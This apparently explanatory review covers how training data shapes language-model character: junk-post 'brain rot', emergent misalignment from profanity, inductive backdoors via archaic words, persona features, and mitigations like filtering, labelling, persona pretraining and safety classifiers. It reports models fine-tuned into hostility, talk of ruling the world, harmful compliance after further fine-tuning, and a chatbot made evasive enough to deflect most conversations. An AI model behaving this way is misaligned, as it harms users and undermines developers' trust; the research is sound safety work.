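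### Trying to undo the damage

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the Llama model they had trained only on junk. They increased the instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, or almost five times as many tokens as the junk. Separately, they continued its pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The extra instruction examples helped more, but neither method restored the model's original performance. The best repaired versions were still worse than the original by 17.3 points at science questions that require reasoning, 9 points at finding information in long texts and 17.4 points at resisting harmful instructions.

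The researchers conclude that the damage is "deeply internalized". These three measures don't include the psychopathy score, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining would have lowered it.

The original model is also a hard standard to meet, because Meta had given it far more post-training than a public set of 50,000 examples can replace. Even training on the control posts had made it worse. Compared with the model trained on those posts, the remaining gaps would be roughly 12, 5 and 11 points. These are still substantial, but part of what the repair failed to restore probably came from Meta's post-training, which any further training might have damaged.

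The effect of junk posts also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model during training. When Xing and colleagues cut it to a tenth of its usual value, the decline largely disappeared.

Register may explain part of the loss of reasoning. In 84% of its wrong answers to the science questions, the junk-trained model hadn't reasoned before answering, and a model that has just trained on posts of under 30 tokens might well learn to be brief. But the popularity of the posts also mattered. When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, the gap in reasoning between junk and control was 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 when they selected by length alone. For harmful instructions, the gap was larger when they selected by length (28.6 points) than by popularity (6.4).

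Asking the model to criticise its own answers raised its error rate. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did. Criticism from a better model therefore makes this one usable but doesn't repair it.

### Swearing without changing the facts

A smaller experiment came closer to changing only the manner of the text. It appears in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. The author, who writes as megasilverfist, had a model answer requests to explain topics taken from Wikipedia titles. A second model rewrote the answers to include frequent swearing while keeping them helpful and preserving the facts. Two models then rejected any rewrites that insulted the reader, added speculation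 or disparaged a people or place, which left about 2,000 examples.

The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the sweary answers and another on the original ones, then asked both copies the questions that Betley and colleagues had used to detect emergent misalignment. Besides swearing, the first copy was hostile to a user, although the screening had removed hostility to readers, and it sometimes spoke as a human being with a past. When a user said they were bored, it swore at them and told them not to be cowardly about it, then offered to get them out of their rut. When a user offered to grant it one wish, it asked for help finding a woman who had left it, whom it described in crude sexual terms.

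An AI judge rated many of the answers as badly misaligned. The author read the 75 with the lowest ratings and found that only 10 were clearly malicious and 2 more were selfish. The judge marked answers down for their language even after the author told it not to. In other low-rated answers, the model said it wanted a body so that it could see the things it had read about, or proposed to rule the world by introducing a global minimum wage. The copy trained on ordinary answers gave no malicious replies.

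According to the author, every answer was consistent with the kind of person who swears a lot. This fits the persona selection model well. The experiment is also better evidence about register than the Brain Rot experiment, because the facts stayed roughly the same. But it used only one small model, and the author made nearly all the judgements, with relatives checking ten of them. The swearing also made the model less coherent, which could explain some of the stranger answers. The rewriting may also have added an attitude that the screening missed, as the author read only 30 of the accepted examples.

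Changing a model's manner doesn't always have such obvious side effects. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, trained models to answer in the relaxed tone of a telephone conversation. As few as 100 examples were enough, and the answers kept their meaning. But the researchers didn't look for changes in character, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warmer tone made models more sycophantic. Like swearing, a pleasant manner may bring other traits with it, but they are harder to notice.

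A related post, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, describes broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on harmless answers that mentioned excrement. The experiment changed the subject of the answers as well as their register, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of register alone, but it suggests that training examples don't need to be harmful to cause broad misbehaviour.

### Old names for birds

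A model can also infer from vocabulary what period a speaker belongs to, and answer as that speaker would. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, describes models that took on a 19th-century outlook after learning archaic bird names. One answer named the electrical telegraph as an important recent invention. The training examples didn't mention telegraphs or dates, and none of them was harmful.

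If old bird names can bring back the 19th century, perhaps forum slang can bring back the forum. But the strength of the inference depends on how much a word reveals about who is using it. Suppose that a model gives a probability of 1% to a 19th-century writer, that half of such writers would use a certain name, and that one modern writer in a thousand would. By Bayes' rule, a single use of the name raises the probability to

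0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

Now suppose that half of all forum posters are hostile, and that hostile posters write "lol" in 12% of their posts and friendly ones in 10%. A "lol" in a post then raises the probability that its author is hostile from 50% to about 55%. These figures are invented, but the two cases do differ, because almost nobody uses the old names today, while kind and unkind people share most of a forum's slang. A casual style should therefore do much less to make a model hostile than a habit that mainly hostile people have, such as sneering at newcomers.

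### The same material as a web page and as an answer

The experiments with swearing and bird names used question-and-answer pairs, which have the same form as an assistant's conversations but differ from most text on the web. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form matters.

They first fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They then searched for internal features that had become more active, much as Wang and colleagues had done to find the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. Some of the features could cause misbehaviour on their own. Turning up the strongest one, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with 35% at most after harmful fine-tuning.

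The researchers ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each feature. The highest-ranked documents were mostly blogs, opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters. They included descriptions of villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and, for features related to sarcasm, mocking articles on many subjects. Vetter and colleagues don't know which documents were in the models' training data, so they identified the kind of text that activates a feature, not necessarily the text that created it.

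For three of the features, they turned the most relevant documents into training examples in two ways. In one version, a model wrote a question that the document could answer, and GPT-4o-mini tidied up the document but kept its content and tone. In the other, GPT-4o-mini used the document only as inspiration and wrote a new question and answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 examples at the same learning rate. "Incoherent" is the share of answers that made too little sense to judge.

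| Training examples | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Gemma 2 9B, incoherent | Gemma 3 27B, misaligned | Gemma 3 27B, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, tidied up | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New answers based on the documents | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The human-written text mostly made the models incoherent. A lower learning rate kept them more coherent, but then they hardly misbehaved. The new answers caused more misbehaviour and much less incoherence. They also worked when the researchers trained one Gemma model on answers based on documents they had found using the other.

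The source material still mattered. When Vetter and colleagues generated answers from randomly chosen documents instead, only 3.8% of Gemma 2's replies and 4.0% of Gemma 3's were misaligned. Writing the material as an assistant's answers accounts for some of the effect and dark material accounts for more, but neither did much alone. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character the model already knows to the role of assistant. On this account, a page about a villain teaches the model about villains, but answers written in a villain's voice teach it that the assistant is a villain.

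The new answers changed the documents' content as well as their register. A fan page might describe how a villain manipulates people, while an answer inspired by it might recommend manipulating people. A question preceded both versions, so its presence can't explain the difference. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of the answers' structure from the effect of phrasing typical of a language model. To separate the two, people would have to write assistant-style answers from the same documents.

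Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment in GPT-4o after training it on human-written text, and their results suggest that the phrasing matters. The misalignment appeared almost only in models that had also become incoherent, and the toxic persona feature wasn't very active in them. One model, trained on ordinary Python code, gave sensible advice about keeping a neighbour off the lawn, then suggested that the user urinate on it every morning. The researchers then had GPT-4o lightly rewrite the answers in four of the datasets. Many of the changes were barely noticeable, but models trained on the new versions were more coherent and less misaligned. Human phrasing may therefore disrupt an already trained assistant simply because it differs from the assistant's own, before the content changes its character much.

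These results make it less likely that some hateful threads in a large corpus would by themselves make an assistant hateful. But they come from fine-tuning finished assistants on about a thousand documents, and pretraining works on a very different scale. Forum habits might also transfer to an assistant more easily than those of the blogs and fan pages in this experiment, because a forum reply often answers a stranger's question, as an assistant does, while a blog post rarely answers anyone.

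### Format with the content held fixed

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, kept the content much closer to constant. In one of their datasets, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects their eligibility to donate blood, and the assistant wrongly replies that it disqualifies them for months. The researchers rewrote such exchanges as programming tasks built on the same false rule. They also rewrote eccentric tastes as code, so that a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos became the output of a function called "preferred_music_style", and insecure code as advice. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

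Their explanation is that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training examples. Before fine-tuning each model, they measured this resemblance as the distance between a test prompt's activations and the average activations for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers always became less harmful as the distance grew. Training on bad advice therefore makes models more harmful than training on bad code does, partly because the test questions look like requests for advice.

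If this holds for forum text, an assistant trained on hostile threads should seem fairly normal in a private chat and behave worse the more its prompts look like a thread. That would be consistent with Grok's replies on X. This is still a guess, because Li and colleagues didn't train on forum posts and studied only fine-tuning.

They also argue that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to an evil persona. When they told models to be evil in the system prompt, harmfulness was high on average and showed no consistent relation to distance. They found no single internal direction behind all the misbehaviour. In Olmo 3.1, the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. A later note in *megasilverfist's shortform*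 compares the sweary model with others and similarly reports at least two distinct directions.

This evidence counts against a single evil character, but not against characters in general. People who swear a lot aren't necessarily the ones who give reckless medical advice, so a model that imitates one group needn't resemble a model that imitates the other. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that a character doesn't have to appear equally in every conversation. Distance predicts where the bad behaviour will appear, but it doesn't explain why a model trained only to swear while explaining Wikipedia topics would start asking about a lost girlfriend.

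## Does filtering or rewriting the training text help?

Developers can change the text a model learns from by removing some of it, labelling it, rewriting it or adding to it. Researchers have tried all four, and each has reduced some kind of bad behaviour in small models. But most of their tests measured toxic language or compliance with dangerous requests. Toxic language overlaps with hostility, though a toxicity score can miss polite agreement with an insult. None of the studies was designed to measure sycophancy. In the one study where researchers tried to give a model a persona, they tested its values more than its stability.

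### Removing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to compare ways of choosing training text. For some models, they removed every document that Perspective API scored above a certain level for toxicity. The table shows results for C4, a cleaned web crawl. As in Gehman and colleagues' test, an opening counted against a model if at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. To test how well the models recognised toxicity, the researchers fine-tuned them on labelled examples and had them classify new ones.

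| Text removed from C4 | Text left | Toxic after harmless opening | Toxic after toxic opening | Change in recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | – |
| Toxicity score above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.6% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2% |
| Anything with a word from a list of rude words | 79% | 31.8% | 74.7% | −1.8% |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.4% |

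The strictest filter halved how often the model produced toxic text after harmless openings, but it removed 39% of the corpus and made the model worse at recognising toxicity. It also lowered scores on question-answering tests by 2.7% on average, although the smaller corpus could explain that. The word list, which resembles DialoGPT's phrase filter, removed more text than the 0.7 threshold for a similar benefit.

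An assistant needs to recognise hostility to avoid joining in. A model that has never seen antisemites write "every damn time" might take it for an ordinary complaint. The results only partly support this worry. The strictest filter lowered the model's score on ToxiGen, a set of subtle statements about minorities, from 91.1 to 90.2. A score of 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The biggest loss, from 84.2 to 75.6, was on hateful messages from a dataset designed to be hard for classifiers.

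Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile. Removing its "social" sources, which include Hacker News, technical-support chat, emails, subtitles and parliamentary proceedings, changed toxic output by 0.4%. Removing books reduced it by 6.2%, and removing web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted reduced it by 5.2%. This is some evidence that conversational text does not in itself make a model toxic. But the social sources made up 1.2% of the corpus, and some of them, such as parliamentary proceedings and office emails, have little in common with angry Reddit threads.

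### Adding 4chan on purpose

Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining, since later training can reduce toxic output. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* extends this idea. The researchers trained a small open model, Olmo-1B, on about 20 billion tokens of ordinary text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions on posts. They raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points while keeping the amount of C4 constant, and trained two models for each share.

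Without steering, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan in their training text rose to 20%. When the researchers steered them away from toxicity, however, the model trained on about 10% 4chan was the least toxic.

Their explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

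Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j ≠ i,

where each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose that toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with medical language about the body. Subtracting 10 units of toxicity then also shifts the model by 8 units along the medical direction, and its medical answers may suffer. If the overlap is 0.3, the shift is only 3 units. A concept that is rare in the training text may get a badly entangled direction, so more examples of toxicity could make it easier to remove without damaging anything else.

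The researchers first tested this in a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. As they added data for a rare feature, its entanglement fell towards the average for the others. For Olmo-1B they used a less direct measure, training simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of each attention head, a part of the network that draws on earlier tokens. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none. The 4chan model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which mattered more for steering because the researchers steered only the 30 best heads.

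The next table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. Loss is the average of −log p over ordinary web text, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
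|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
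| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model had lower toxicity scores after every treatment, but strong steering damaged it badly. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that it gave correct tokens, on average, only a little over half the probability it had given them before. The same nominal strength did less harm to the model without 4chan. Lower entanglement in the 4chan model should have had the opposite effect, unless the steering method pushed that model harder.

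A fairer comparison uses treatments that left the models with a similar loss, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the other (2.88). With these treatments, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO results are more convincing, because the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests and its loss was almost the same.

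The models were also tiny by current standards. Olmo 3's pretraining used nearly 300 times as much text, and the best share of 4chan for a model of that size could be quite different. A less cleaned web crawl may already contain enough toxic text. The researchers recommend finding the right share by experiment and warn against using 25%.

The experiment measures hostility only with Perspective API scores, so it can't show whether the treated models would still politely agree with a bigot. It also doesn't isolate the effect of forum register, because 4chan posts differ from C4 in manner, subject and hostility, and the researchers didn't add text from a friendly forum for comparison.

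### Whose writing the filters remove

Developers still commonly filter pretraining text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal data, then separately training the model on safety principles. Such filters depend on automatic judgements of what is offensive or well written, and these judgements are biased against some writers.

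Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. They then measured the models' perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is higher when a model gives a text lower probability. One method, which adjusts activations as the model writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in "White-aligned English" and by 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The models also wrote worse continuations of tweets in African American English and were more likely to change the subject.

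The bias came from the examples that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the group names as signs of toxicity. Xu and colleagues tested further training and methods that act while the model writes, but not filters on pretraining text. Perspective API has a similar bias, though, and a developer who filters with it might not notice, because the finished model's replies don't show what text was removed.

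Quality filters have a different bias. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. The filter learns to tell Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages, then favours text that resembles the first group. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values added about one percentage point, and all the school and area characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

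The filter also gave some registers higher scores than others. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those using "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower than articles of similar topic and length, and each doubling of length raised the score by about 9 points. If the same pattern held for forum posts, an 800-word article would outscore a 50-word reply by 35 points because of length alone. A developer using the filter could therefore remove a lot of conversation unintentionally.

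A filter that scores conversational text low doesn't necessarily make a model nicer. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference between the scores of reliable and unreliable news sites. When Longpre and colleagues applied a similar quality filter to C4, toxic output rose by 7% to 11%. Books may be part of the reason, since they score highly but contain more profanity and sex than most web pages. These results suggest that quality filters mostly select for writing style, and that formal writing doesn't always have good content.

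### Penalties and labels

A filter usually keeps or discards a whole document, so a single insult can cause it to discard a long, useful thread. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) first tried to choose better documents to discard, using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example raises the probability of a particular output, to find those that contributed most to toxic text. Removing up to 10% of the corpus this way reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third but made the model substantially worse at predicting ordinary text.

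They had more success when they scored individual tokens and kept the documents. They selected about 2% of the tokens and trained the model with

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens).

The first sum rewards the model for predicting ordinary tokens, the second penalises it for predicting the selected ones, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training with this objective reduced toxicity up to tenfold in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models reportedly lack the internal toxic directions found in ordinary ones. This is nearly the opposite of the 4chan approach, which is meant to make the direction clearer so that developers can remove it later. If Longpre and colleagues are right about the trade-off, a model without such a direction might avoid insults but have more trouble recognising them.

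Labelling lets a model learn from toxic text without imitating it by default. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence in a corpus of 3.3 billion tokens, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence, but the researchers always started with the "good" marker when generating text. In the mixture formula for many speakers, the "good" marker shifts probability towards the speakers who write civil sentences.

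Labelling the training text reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model did about as well as an ordinary one on tests of language understanding. Filtering also worked well against toxicity, but it lowered performance more. Labels worked better when the researchers used them throughout pretraining than when they introduced them for the last half or tenth of it. However, the models had only 124 million parameters, and only the toxicity task is relevant to an assistant's character, because it relates to hostility. The other two tasks were avoiding personal data and following a style guide for computer code.

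The 4chan researchers tried two other labelling methods, using C4 alone. These reduced the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to about 20, but the RealToxicityPrompts score fell only from 31.2 to between 28 and 30. Labels may be less useful in a corpus with few sentences to label as bad.

### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a corpus whose documents they had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Another model rewrote the documents that scored 1 to 3 to explain the harm. One original page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, above an empty comment section. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent answers, "Oh, sweetie, that's a very difficult and sad picture." The researchers turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant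 refuses a harmful request, and then into moral lessons based on those conversations.

All the models refused nearly every harmful request after safety training. Differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned them again on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one above it.

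| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus tags marking harmful text | About 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to harmful material it has never seen. Their figures show a larger drop from refusals (8.5 points) than from moral lessons (5.1 points), although they describe the lessons as bringing the largest gain. The tags helped much less when the researchers introduced them only during fine-tuning, and the model then fulfilled about 30% of harmful requests.

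None of this measures the character of an assistant's ordinary replies. A model that refuses to write malware can still be condescending to beginners. The rewriting could make sycophancy worse, though nobody has tested SafeLM for this. Much of it replaces a web page's neutral tone with a gentle one, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, warmth made models more sycophantic.

*Alignment Pretraining* added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The documents about good behaviour reduced a score for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, while those about bad behaviour raised it. Post-training weakened both effects but did not erase them. *Story Imprinting* found that models pick up habits most easily from characters who resemble the assistant, and an AI in a document resembles the assistant more closely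 than any human forum user does. Forum complaints about devious chatbots might therefore matter more than insults between people, but the pretraining experiment didn't use forum text or measure hostility or sycophancy.

### Giving the assistant a voice from the start

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried to put the assistant into the pretraining text. They started with 500 billion tokens from the corpus behind Olmo 3 and used the SafeLM classifier to find harmful documents. They added comments to all of these and to an equally large sample of harmless documents, so that the persona would not appear only in harmful ones. The documents with comments made up about 10% of the total.

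Each comment is a first-person reflection that another model wrote by following a constitution, a written set of values. The reflection appears at a random point, after a marker that shows a change of speaker, and responds only to the text before it. In a thread where people are mocking a newcomer, for example, a reflection might say that the newcomer deserves a patient answer and cite the relevant article of the constitution. Reflections average 53 tokens and add only 0.55% to the corpus, but generating 51 million of them with a model costs money.

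The researchers compared several versions of the model. One learned from the original text, while the filtered model wasn't trained to predict any of the harmful documents. The others received the reflections from the beginning of pretraining, only in a final stage, or both. All then had the same post-training on 300,000 single exchanges. The main tests measured how well the models followed the constitution, whether they resisted attempts to bypass their safety training, and how they handled moral dilemmas in which one option was risky, such as hiding fabricated results so that patients could keep getting a drug.

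On the dilemmas, models that received the reflections from the beginning chose the risky option less often than those that received them only at the end. The difference was about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points in one with 3 billion. Filtering produced no such improvement in the larger model. Adding the reflections at the end worked at least as well as starting early for resisting attempts to bypass safety training.

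Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially as the larger model also trained on five times as much text. The researchers measured choices by comparing the probabilities the models gave each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. A model that gives the honest option a higher probability may still mislead a user in conversation.

The benefit of the early start also depended on matching post-training. The researchers had rewritten the post-training replies to include reflections like those in pretraining. When they used the original replies to the same questions instead, the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. Minder and colleagues call the missing step "persona binding", in which later training needs to connect the persona the model has already learned to the assistant. Using the same marker in both stages made little difference,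 so the connection seems to depend mainly on the content and style of the replies.

Another result suggests that something does carry over from pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Across five such articles, models that had seen the reflections from the start still cited the article 21% as often as before on average, while the model without reflections never cited it.

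Experiments with the smaller model also suggest that the voice of the comments matters. With third-person comments or plain summaries of the document, the model followed the constitution about as closely as a model trained without comments. This fits the persona selection model, since only first-person comments show a speaker who has values and whom the assistant could become. The experiments are too narrow to support the researchers' conclusion that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining, because they tested only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

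The study measured one kind of stability, which is how well the persona survived further training. After 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, all the models did worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but those that had started early still did better than the others. Resistance to harmful requests fell sharply in all the models. On one set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

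Users are more likely to notice instability within a conversation. The researchers define a persona mainly by consistent values, and their post-training used only single exchanges. They could test whether an early start prevents this drift by running their models through Lu and colleagues' 15-turn conversations about grief and AI consciousness.

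## Which remedies applied after pretraining worked, and what did they cost?

Pretraining a large model again is expensive, so a developer whose assistant insults or flatters people usually looks for a cheaper fix. The developer can add an external check to the finished model or train the model further. Between 2020 and 2022, most of this work dealt with hostility. Newer methods can target almost any trait, but researchers have tested them mainly on small models and short exchanges.

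### Changing the subject

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, compared several ways of making Facebook's first BlenderBot less offensive. The most effective one left the model unchanged and used a separate classifier to check both sides of the conversation, as the later BlenderBot 3 also did. If the classifier flagged something, the bot suggested a new topic from a list of 1,087 harmless ones. In one test conversation, a user said that they made fun of old people because old people were gross. BlenderBot agreed when it ran without the classifier, but with the classifier in place it offered to talk about the singer Gary Numan instead.

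Classifiers trained on ordinary insults miss subtler provocation, so the researchers paid crowdworkers to goad chatbots into saying something offensive. They collected 5,784 of these conversations, trained a new classifier on most of them, and tested each system's next reply in 180 others. Three people judged whether each reply was safe. Separately, judges compared ordinary conversations and chose the bot they would rather talk to for a long time. In the last column, 50% means no preference.

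| System | Safe replies when goaded | Judges who preferred it to plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| With an ordinary safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| With a classifier trained on goading | 94.4% | 47% |
| With a classifier for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% |
| With the goading and topic classifiers | 96.6% | 51% |
| Trained to change the subject, no classifier | 75.6% | 46% |

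Only the 37% figure is clearly different from 50%. The topic classifier steered the bot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex, which made it change the subject in 8.0% of replies in ordinary chats. The classifier trained on goading made it change the subject in 0.3%. How the bot dodged also mattered. When the researchers trained BlenderBot to give a bland apology instead of suggesting a topic, only 40% of judges preferred the apologizing version to the plain one.

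The crowdworkers' conversations had 14 turns, seven of them the bot's. If each reply independently had a 94.4% chance of being safe, only about 67% of these conversations would contain no unsafe reply. In practice, the odds of an offensive reply rose by about 15% with each message, which Xu and colleagues attributed to people discovering each bot's weak points.

Another drawback of a classifier is that anyone who runs an open model can remove it. The researchers therefore also tried to train the safe behaviour into BlenderBot. Wherever a classifier flagged a training example, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, then fine-tuned the model on the result. This helped, but less than running the same classifier alongside the model. It also made the bot evasive, and it changed the subject after 66% of the Reddit conversations it was given. Another version, trained on such examples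 from the start of pretraining, did so after 97%, yet gave safe replies in only 68.3% of the goading tests. It seems to have learned to change the subject after almost anything resembling Reddit. Judges didn't notice because they saw it only in friendly chats, where it hardly ever did this.

Polite examples alone offered little protection against goading. BlenderBot's fine-tuning on friendly conversations had cut the share of replies that a classifier flagged in similar conversations from 8.1% to 1.8%. In the goading test, however, 55.0% of its replies were safe, compared with 57.2% for the version without that fine-tuning. Asking for a gentler manner didn't help either, and it was evidently much easier to bring out the forum's hostility than to suppress it. A smaller model gave safe replies 62.2% of the time with no requested style, 60.0% when set to "calm" and 21.1% when set to "hostile".

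### Learning from raters and users

Google relied more on human ratings for LaMDA, which had also learned from forum dialogue. Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with the model, some ordinary, some on sensitive subjects and some deliberately hostile. Other crowdworkers judged whether each reply was safe. Google also collected ratings from another 6,400 conversations on whether replies made sense, were specific to the conversation and were interesting.

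The developers fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these ratings as well as to write replies. It could then draft several answers, discard those it predicted to be unsafe, and rank the rest by

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

Suppose "I don't know" has probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, which give a score of 2.8. A fuller answer with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 3.5, so the model can't do well just by being bland. The developers also used the predicted ratings to pick 800,000 good turns out of 2.5 million taken from the pretraining dialogue, and fine-tuned LaMDA on those. Much of the fine-tuning data therefore came from the same kind of conversation that had caused the problem.

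*LaMDA* reports that this fine-tuning raised the share of safe replies from 88.0% to 94.6%. Replies also became more sensible (from 80.2% to 92.8%) and more interesting (from 15.8% to 23.2%), so the gain in safety didn't come from making them dull. Without the fine-tuning, increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters had raised the share of safe replies much less, from 84.8% to 88.0%.

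"Safe" here covered hostility along with other problems, such as harmful suggestions and unfair bias. One of the paper's examples concerns rudeness. The pretrained model, playing Mount Everest, told a user who asked its height that they were "probably not worthy of such information yet". The fine-tuned model gave the height.

The fine-tuning may also have made LaMDA better at staying in character. Raters judged that 91% of its replies suited the role of Mount Everest, up from 85%, and 89% suited the role of a music recommender, up from 84%. With about 150 replies per version, these gains could be due to chance. The developers suspected that LaMDA broke character because its training data mostly showed people acting as people rather than as something non-human.

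The ratings used to fine-tune LaMDA did not test for sycophancy. The raters were onlookers rather than the people LaMDA was answering, so they had one less reason to reward flattery. But nobody asked them whether a reply was too agreeable, so the model could still have learned to please. Collecting the ratings was slow and expensive, even though they amounted to less than 0.001% of the pretraining data.

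Feedback from ordinary users is much cheaper, but some of them are trolls. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried to identify the trolls and discount their feedback. They used the Meta benchmark in which trolls raised a safety classifier's error rate from 4% to 31% by giving the wrong label 80% of the time.

They split the labelled messages into groups. For each group, they trained a classifier on all the others and compared its predictions with the users' labels. Removing only the messages whose labels disagreed with the predictions lowered the error rate to 19%. Removing all messages from users whose labels disagreed too often, along with suspicious messages from everyone else, lowered it to 12%. Knowing exactly which users were trolls would have lowered it to 8%.

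A gentler version gave each message a score,

trust = α × agreement on this message + (1 − α) × average agreement on the user's other messages,

and removed messages with low scores. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that a user's label for a borderline joke has an agreement score of 0.4. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the message scores 0.65 and probably stays. If they average 0.1, it scores 0.25 and probably goes. This version had an error rate of 15% with trolls and did no harm when there were none, whereas the stricter method raised the error rate from 4% to 5% by discarding some honest labels.

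Both methods failed against users who sent only subtle abuse and always labelled it safe. With such users, the error rate was 21% under ordinary training and 28% under the method that otherwise worked best. Ju and colleagues consider such trolls realistic. They trained only a classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how much politer a chatbot would become.

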